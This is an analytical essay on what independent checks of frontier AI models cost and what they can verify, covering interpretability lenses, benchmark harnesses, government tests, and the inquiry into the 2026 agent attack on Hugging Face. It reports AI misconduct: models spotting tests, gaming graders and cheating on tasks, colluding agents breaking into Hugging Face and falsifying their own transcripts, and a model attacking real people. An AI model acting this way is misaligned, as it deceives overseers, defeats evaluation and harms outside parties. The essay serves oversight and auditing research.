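In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues), a study mainly of its closed model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to list words that a model is disposed to output, now or later, even if it never outputs them.

The lens relies on a simple measurement. If an activation in a middle layer changes slightly, the final layer changes too, and calculus gives the size and direction of that effect. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 prompts and many positions in the text:

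J = average of (change in the final layer, at this token or a later one ÷ change in layer ℓ at this token)

Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researcher reads the tokens with the highest scores. Averaging removes effects that occur only in one context.

The lens is much cheaper than a full set of autoencoders. For a model like R1, J has about 51 million numbers per layer, or 6.3 GB for all 61 layers at two bytes per number. Calculating it exactly takes 7,168 backward passes through the model for each prompt. For 1,000 prompts, assuming 500 tokens each, this would take about 184 GPU-hours and cost $500 to $650. All these figures are calculated. The lens's directions are also already associated with words, so nobody has to label them.

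When Sonnet 4.5 read search results that contained a prompt injection (text planted to hijack the model), the lens showed that the model had flagged them as suspicious. In safety tests, words such as "leverage" and "panic" appeared in the lens even when the model's answers did not mention them. The lens covers only single-token concepts, apart from some experimental extensions, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The representations it finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer, according to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

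Outsiders have repeated part of this work. According to the introduction to the commentary Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model. By November, researchers were using the lens for other questions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to identify which words a direction in the activations makes a model more likely to produce, and *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) uses it to study collusion between AI agents.

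These studies support the method, but they can't confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude, because that would require Claude's activations. Anthropic would have to give an outside examiner access to them or run the lens on prompts the examiner had chosen.

### Do these tools find what cheaper tests miss?

The best argument for studying internals is that models can recognise tests. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens output during some safety evaluations. When they suppressed the corresponding activations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that were absent in the unaltered tests, so behavioural testing alone would have missed them. Ahlqvist and colleagues tried the obvious alternative of making tests more realistic, but their conversations were still usually recognisable as tests.

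The lens also picked up signs of behaviour that researchers had planted. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. It showed "secretly" and "trick" in another model, trained to write malicious code. These results are encouraging, but such words are easier to notice when the examiner already knows what the model has learned to do. A transcript of 10,000 tokens on a model with 61 layers produces 610,000 word lists, one for each token at each layer, and an examiner without that knowledge would have to decide which ones to read.

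Google DeepMind is more doubtful about sparse autoencoders. When it released its largest collection of them, it announced that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", although it still hoped they would be useful. McDougall and colleagues say that autoencoders introduce errors and miss some features, and that there is no agreed way to measure their quality. They list as open problems whether anyone can find practical tasks for comparing autoencoders with simpler methods, including ones that use only a model's outputs, and how well autoencoders would do on those tasks. This uncertainty is a good reason for an examiner with limited funds to try a probe or a behavioural test first.

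In an auditing exercise, one group trains a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. This gives more direct evidence than a demonstration by people who know the answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an exercise with four teams. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural attacks and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had only black-box access, did not find it.

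The exercise supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show that teams succeeded because of autoencoders. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and searching documents for suspicious content is much cheaper than training an autoencoder. With only four teams, differences in skill or luck could also explain part of the result. A better comparison would give several teams the same training data and time, but let only some of them see the activations.

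## Checking developers' claims

In the examinations described so far, outsiders mostly chose their own questions about a model. They can also check a developer's claims, such as a test score, a training cost or an account of how the company uses its own models. Checking a claim can take a few minutes of arithmetic or millions of dollars of computing, and outsiders cannot check some claims on any budget.

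### Benchmark scores and the choice of harness

An examiner checks a benchmark score by running the benchmark again, which costs as much as any other sweep of the same size. The result can still differ from the developer's if the two used different harnesses. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is an extreme example. People can solve all of its turn-based games, but the games come without instructions, so the player has to discover each game's rules and goal.

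In September 2026, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here:

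| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

These prices cover the whole semi-private set, which the foundation does not publish. Assuming the set has 50 games, the best scores cost about $520 and $380 per game. Human players received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. All 12 combinations of harness and effort cost about $358,500 in total (calculated), so even a well-funded outside group would probably have to choose one or two.

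The two best scores support different claims. The 62.7% is the fairer basis for ranking models from different developers, because every model uses the same interface. The 99.9% is better evidence of what a customer could achieve with the features OpenAI provides. Astra essentially solved the benchmark in the harness with those features, but not in the shared one. Neither score shows that Astra has general intelligence, and ARC Prize does not claim otherwise. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

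Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported large gains for Sol from changing the harness to retain its reasoning and compact its context.

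An earlier dispute concerned the score of OpenAI's o3 model on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of more than 25%. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released o3 also differed from the version OpenAI had announced. The retest showed how the model users could buy performed, but it could not establish whether the original score was accurate.

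### The US government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has checked the claims of several Chinese developers. Its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

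The gap was largest on tests that DeepSeek had not reported:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from some of the tasks |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
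| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

A badly configured server could also have lowered DeepSeek's scores. To rule this out, CAISI reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, so at an assumed 20,000 output tokens per question, one pass would cost about $14 at DeepSeek's prices (our calculation). CAISI had also committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

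To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the same sigmoid function that probes use. CAISI then put ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

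CAISI also compared costs. It chose GPT-5.4 mini as the closest American competitor in ability and price, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. V4 Pro's list price was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's for fresh input but about a fifth of it for cached input (arithmetic), which gives V4 Pro an advantage in long runs. The comparison included only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failures, which made up most of the spending in Irregular's tests.

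The eight-month figure depends on several choices that other examiners might make differently. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, although V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and did far worse on hacking. It allowed one million weighted tokens per task for hacking and PortBench, probably a much smaller budget than the 50 million tokens in AISI's cyber tests, although the two units are not directly comparable. AISI found that newer models gained more from large budgets, so a larger budget could change the gap. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified also tend to be lower than other examiners', which it attributes partly to its token budgets and harness.

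Outsiders can't fully check CAISI's work either. PortBench is private, which keeps its tasks out of training data but also prevents DeepSeek from examining them. Critics have another reason for caution because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the success of American companies. In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. But in 2026 it found that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American competitor, which suggests that it doesn't report only what favours US developers. The larger gap on private tests is also consistent with the LessWrong analysis of open models.

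CAISI has since published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards. In July, CAISI and AISI published their preliminary cyber assessment of Kimi K3. One test in it, ExploitBench, records milestones on the way to a working exploit, so CAISI could distinguish between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 even though neither completed a full exploit. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The Decoder pointed out that the simulated company network had no active defenders.

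### A study that states its replication cost

Independent examiners also make claims that others may want to check. Most published examinations don't include an estimate of what a repeat would cost, but *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) includes an itemised one. In that study, 12 models read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation.

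| Part of the study | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|
| Collecting the transcripts | $237 |
| Six models judging one another's transcripts | $213 |
| Regenerating the ends of conversations to different depths | $1,968 |
| Main comparison across benchmarks | $1,763 |
| Two checks on the effect of writing style | $151 |
| Retries | $37 |
| Total | $4,369 |

Batch discounts on Anthropic's models reduced the total to $2,627. The estimate uses January 2026 prices and ignores prompt caching, which would lower it further. It also excludes a $4,642 sweep that helped choose the questions. Repeating the sweep to check that choice would bring the total to about $9,000 at list prices.

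Itemised costs let a sceptic check one claim at a time. For example, Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in ratings depended on which model had written the real-use transcripts. The experiment behind this finding cost only $213. Repeating it would reveal a coding error or an unlucky sample, but not a flaw in the design, such as models concealing what they recognise, because the repeat would have the same flaw.

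### Estimates that depend on reading transcripts

In June 2026, METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, but the model cheated too much for METR to measure it. More runs could not have solved this problem. The test suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning.

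Sol often cheated. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Its estimate depended heavily on how it counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
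|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the cheating runs as failures may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly without a shortcut. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several long tasks. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do and produces a figure far outside the range in which the suite is reliable.

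The estimate therefore depends on finding the cheating, which takes a lot of labour. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how staff did this for earlier models. For some tasks they examined runs with unusually high scores, and for others they used a second model to flag suspicious ones. Both methods raised many false alarms, so staff read the flagged runs themselves.

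As an invented example, suppose an examiner has 600 transcripts, each takes half an hour to read, and staff time costs $100 an hour. Reading them all takes 300 hours and costs $30,000. If an automated filter flags 10% of them, reading only those takes 30 hours and costs $3,000. At 200,000 tokens per transcript, the filter itself would cost about $240 at GPT-6.2 Sol's input price. METR has not published the hours its Sol evaluation took.

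A filter saves money only on the runs it clears, and some of those may contain cheating. When METR compared its two methods on one set of runs, they found five cases between them. The second model found four, and the search for high scores found three. In a progress report, METR (2026) says it has since improved its automated monitors. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also recommends AI tools for this work because reading every transcript can take too long. It advises examiners to review transcripts whenever they test a new model, even on an old benchmark, since the model may find new ways to cheat.

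Even examiners who read every run carefully have to decide what counts as cheating. METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test and using strategies that the task forbids, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model does either. Two examiners who define cheating differently could publish different estimates even if they agree about what happened in every run.

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

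### Automated checks of the tests themselves

Examiners can look for faulty tasks before they test a model. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model read each task's instructions, reference answer and grading code. It then assessed whether five experienced developers, given only the instructions, would mostly write solutions that the grader would accept.

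It found major faults in 25.7% of tasks and minor ones in another 15.1%. Some instructions left out essential information. Other tasks needed software that was missing from the test environment, and some graders rejected correct answers or accepted trivially wrong ones. Safety and alignment benchmarks had the highest rate of major faults, at 42.2%. Many of these tests rely on another model's judgement or a complicated marking scheme, which is harder to get right than a single numerical answer.

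Prompt caching kept the average cost of an inspection low, at about $0.60, so checking a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost $200 to $400. At the average rate, the whole study would have cost about $20,600.

Staff still have to check the automated auditor's findings. When Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 findings of major faults by hand, 73% were correct as stated and 91% were at least partly correct. If the auditor flags 129 of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and we assume that each takes 20 minutes to review at $100 an hour, the review would take 43 hours and cost $4,300, more than ten times the price of the automated audit.

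The auditor also misses real faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently fixed 21 problems. The auditor clearly identified 14 of them, even with transcripts of earlier runs. Without transcripts, it flagged 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for faults of any kind. In February 2026, OpenAI reported flawed tests in at least 59.4% (about 82) of 138 tasks from that benchmark that models often failed.

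Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Removing hard but fair tasks would also raise scores, so the increase does not prove that the flagged tasks were faulty. But at this price, an examiner has little reason to skip the audit before spending thousands of dollars on a sweep. The audit may also find some of the loopholes that models like Sol exploit, although a model that spends hours on a task could still find others.

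### A training cost

Some claims can be checked for consistency without running anything. DeepSeek's technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, says that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to about $5.6 million. The report also says that the model has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training gives the number of operations:

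6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The chips ran for 2.788 million hours, or about 1.0 × 10¹⁰ seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives the speed each chip must have sustained:

(3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (1.0 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours imply that each H800 ran at about a third of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, or about a sixth of its peak with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Well-run training jobs can reach such speeds, so the claim is plausible. If DeepSeek had reported 300,000 chip-hours, each chip would have needed about 3.0 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, which is above its peak in either format, so a reader could have rejected the claim with a calculator.

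The check tests only whether the figures are consistent with each other. Anyone with the weights can confirm the number of active parameters, but the number of tokens and the hours come from DeepSeek. If the company had understated both by the same factor, the calculation would give the same speed.

According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.6 million covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the purchase price of the chips and staff pay. So the result also does not support the popular belief that DeepSeek developed the model for that sum.

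Repeating the run would cost about $7.6 million to $9.8 million, calculated from October 2026 rents for H100s, which have the same peak speed as H800s but faster connections between chips. An outside group would also need 14.8 trillion tokens of suitable text, and DeepSeek has not released its own. Even a successful repeat would show only that the reported training cost is achievable, not what DeepSeek spent.

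A short test could provide much of the same evidence. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips. The group could rent that many H100s for one hour, for about $5,600 to $7,200 (arithmetic), and count the tokens processed. At the rate reported for the main part of the training, the total should be about 11 billion (arithmetic). The rent would be a small part of the expense, because engineers would first have to write comparable training software and make 256 servers work together. The free calculation is enough unless someone has a particular reason to doubt the reported speed.

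### Claims about what happens inside a company

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. The figure was for August, up from less than 1% in February. This share matters for safety because models that do much of the work on their successors could speed up AI development and make it harder for people to check.

Outsiders can't reproduce this figure, however much computing power they have, because the evidence is in project records, conversations and code that only Anthropic holds. They could test whether Claude is able to lead a research project, but not how often Anthropic's staff let it do so. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work. The ratings may be good, but an outsider can't assess them without seeing at least some of the underlying records. The percentage also depends on how the company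 divides its research into units, since one large project could count once or as dozens of small tasks.

With access, the check would be fairly cheap. An examiner could draw 400 pieces of work at random and have people rate them without seeing the models' ratings. If the true share is 26%, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. Assuming half an hour per item and a wage of $100 an hour, the ratings would take 200 hours and cost $20,000. Having two people rate each item would double the cost but show how much the result depends on personal judgement. The examiner would have to draw the sample from a complete list, because a company that supplied its own selection could choose the most favourable cases.

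METR met the same limit when it considered OpenAI's monitoring of its own models. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved inside the company. METR found this reassuring because it suggested OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. But if later models appeared to behave better, they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

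## Staff, time and secure facilities: the inquiry into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done. Their access was close to the kind METR had said ordinary pre-release tests lack. The researchers described their working conditions in enough detail to show where the time and money went.

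The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the way the task requires. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents with impossible tasks found they could leave messages for one another on a shared service for installing software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their recorded reasoning suggests they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

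### The terms of the inquiry

Goyal and colleagues call the inquiry the "sole external investigation" of the attack. They say three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions, could not query the main model, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. The investigators' own account supports nearly all of this and adds important detail.

The team consisted of two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. The two organisations published a joint report. OpenAI also engaged other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

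The six days were spread over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but it invited the team back twice after the team noted gaps in the data in its drafts. The team also wrote and revised the report off site, so the work took four weeks in all, from the agreement on 29 July to publication on 26 August.

Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for similar inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour, and set the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. The difference hardly matters, since almost all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later.

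The team could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the team's private report, and cut some details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting future investigators affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but readers can't tell how the report would have differed without that worry.

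One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. No such body exists for AI. According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack did not trigger the duty to report incidents under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Even if it had, that duty would not have let investigators into the building, so the inquiry depended on OpenAI's consent.

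### How the evidence changed between visits

The team received much more material on the later visits:

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message board entries | Token limit per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

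Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, so they amount to only about 70,000 messages and files. The full set arrived late on the last day of the first visit, when the team had almost no time left to study it.

The transcripts were a bigger problem. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of them concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

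For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search that returned the transcript of every agent that had used the main message board. This time the team traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. It estimates that it finally had slightly over 90% of the board's activity.

The extra transcripts changed the findings. The team did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. At least 96 transcripts contained such entries. All the entries the team found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned, the public report would have covered less than a third of the activity and would not have mentioned the falsified records.

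Random tracing is useful for other examiners. It takes little computing, and it gave the team a number to show OpenAI when asking for more data.

### More text than people could read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Assuming an average of 2 million, the 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens, or nearly 2 billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 130,000 hours to read them, or 65 working years.

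The team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. One search was for attempts to warn a human. It found between three and six agents that had considered doing so, and none that had done it.

OpenAI provided the tokens for free, and the team estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is about $22,000 for each of the 18 person-days on site. At $100 an hour, three people working six 12-hour days would cost $21,600, so the tokens were probably worth many times as much as the investigators' time on site. The sweeps may account for a small part of the total, since twelve passes through 2.6 billion tokens would cost about $62,000 at GPT-6.2 Sol's input price. Follow-up searches, in which agents managed large groups of other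 agents, probably used much of the rest.

The limit on tokens per minute mattered as well as the money. By calculation, twelve passes would take 13 hours at 40 million tokens a minute, but less than an hour and a half at 400 million. OpenAI also had to switch off the filters that normally stop Sol from discussing hacking, because they had blocked the analysis.

Sol was a risky choice of analyst because agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The team caught it making several errors. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The team saw no sign that Sol had lied to protect other agents, but doubted that they would have noticed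 such lies.

The team did not have time to check everything its agents wrote, which came to well over a thousand pages of analysis. At three minutes a page, one person would need 50 hours to read 1,000 pages, before comparing any of it with the transcripts. For three of the twelve sweeps, the team says it did not have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

### Whether compute, time or access was the limit

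Compute was not the main obstacle, but only because OpenAI paid for it and raised the limits. An outside group without free credits would have needed $400,000 at short notice.

A lack of time limited how carefully the team could check its results. With a few more weeks, three people could have read the neglected sweeps and compared more of Sol's claims with the original transcripts. The evidence for the main findings is still fairly strong, because the messages exist independently of Sol's summaries and the random tracing shows that the final data was nearly complete.

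The team could answer only the questions its access allowed. It did not study how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. Even with longer visits, the team would have needed a wider agreement to study any of these and, for some, training records and a working copy of the model. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months and would need deep access.

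A second inquiry from the same summer gives an idea of what a working model adds. On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) published a study of the causes on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery.

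That study had six authors, and they could run the model again. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put Mythos 5 into simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The METR team could read what OpenAI's agents had written about their reasons, but could not test those reasons by changing the situation and running the agents again. However, AISI was investigating a failure in its own test, so its study was less independent of the institution at fault than METR's was.

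### Days instead of weeks before a release

Pre-release testing has similar shortages. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July, some testers said they now got far less time with a new model than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model, with a limit on the number of tokens. These accounts come from only a few testers, but OpenAI's 14-business-day limit on changes to the gpt-oss study suggests that short deadlines are not new.

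Such a limit can rule out a test that the examiner could easily afford. AISI's suite of 96 cyber tasks, with five runs per task and 50 million tokens per run, could use up to 24 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 2 million tokens a minute, using them all would take more than eight days, or 33 if four groups shared the limit equally. An examiner with only five days would have to cut tasks, runs per task or tokens per run. At the 400 million tokens a minute that OpenAI finally gave the METR team, the full 24 billion would take an hour.

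Higher limits use some of the developer's chip capacity, but they cost much less than delaying a release and are probably the cheapest improvement a company could offer its testers. They would not help much with work that people must do, such as fixing a harness or reading transcripts for signs of cheating.

Harder tests also cost money to build. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to make a harder version of a well-known cyber benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. At those prices, twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, far more than most of the sweeps that would use them.

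Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testers face short deadlines and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily: "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." More public money could pay for staff and tokens, but testers would still depend on the companies' willingness to let them in.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that outsiders should not wait until just before release to test a model, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument. OpenAI says that it never intended to release the model behind most of the attack, so a pre-release test might never have covered it.

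### What "Frontier AI Auditing" proposes

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a more demanding arrangement in January, six months before the attack. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its decisions about safety and the models it uses only internally. They define four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
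- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Depending on the level, auditors might see model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its chips, and governance documents. They would also interview staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict nondisclosure agreements.

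The METR team had some of this, including unredacted transcripts and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. It had no direct access to the company's infrastructure, and the agreement fixed its questions in advance. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope as new issues emerge. They would let companies correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions.

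Brundage and colleagues write that such an audit needs expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that organisations form consortia when none has enough of its own. In a hypothetical audit, eight people working for three months at $100 an hour would cost about $416,000. The METR team used tokens worth close to that amount in six days, so a budget that covers only salaries could be far too small.

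One audit would not be enough either, because a company's models and software change so often that the findings can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose combining periodic deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents, which means paying for a permanent team.

Deeper access also brings risks, because every additional person who can reach a model's weights or the company's records is another possible source of a leak. *Secure third-party access to frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security research institute RUSI, drew on 39 experts to match kinds of access with their risks and ways to reduce them.

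### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but belong to an outside organisation. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

The Hugging Face inquiry supports the idea in two ways. The METR team spent much of its short time finding out how OpenAI had assembled the data and what was missing. Embedded evaluators would already know the systems and the people, so they could start work on the day of an incident. They could also investigate early signs of trouble. OpenAI's report shows that there were several before the attack:

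- In May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cyber test whose agents were using the software service to communicate. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the service had failed under the agents' activity, OpenAI found that they had gained administrator-level control of it.

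An outsider with access to these records could have asked for a longer pause. But some of OpenAI's own staff had the same information and did not see how serious it was, so embedded evaluators would need the authority to act on a warning or direct access to someone with that authority.

The main argument against embedding is that assessors can lose their independence. People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and they depend on the company for access, information and perhaps pay. METR accepts no payment from developers for such assessments, yet its team felt some pressure to preserve good relations after only six days on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company.

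Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have a lot of access, with a larger group of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence. The outside auditors can also repeat one another's work, while nobody else may be able to check what an embedded evaluator saw.

The value of the September pledges therefore depends on how many evaluators each company admits, who pays them and whether they can publish without permission. Five full-time evaluators at $100 an hour would cost about $1 million a year per company (5 × 2,000 hours × $100), excluding tokens, which is little for a frontier developer. Giving up control over what the evaluators publish would be a much larger concession, and it would make their conclusions more credible to outsiders.

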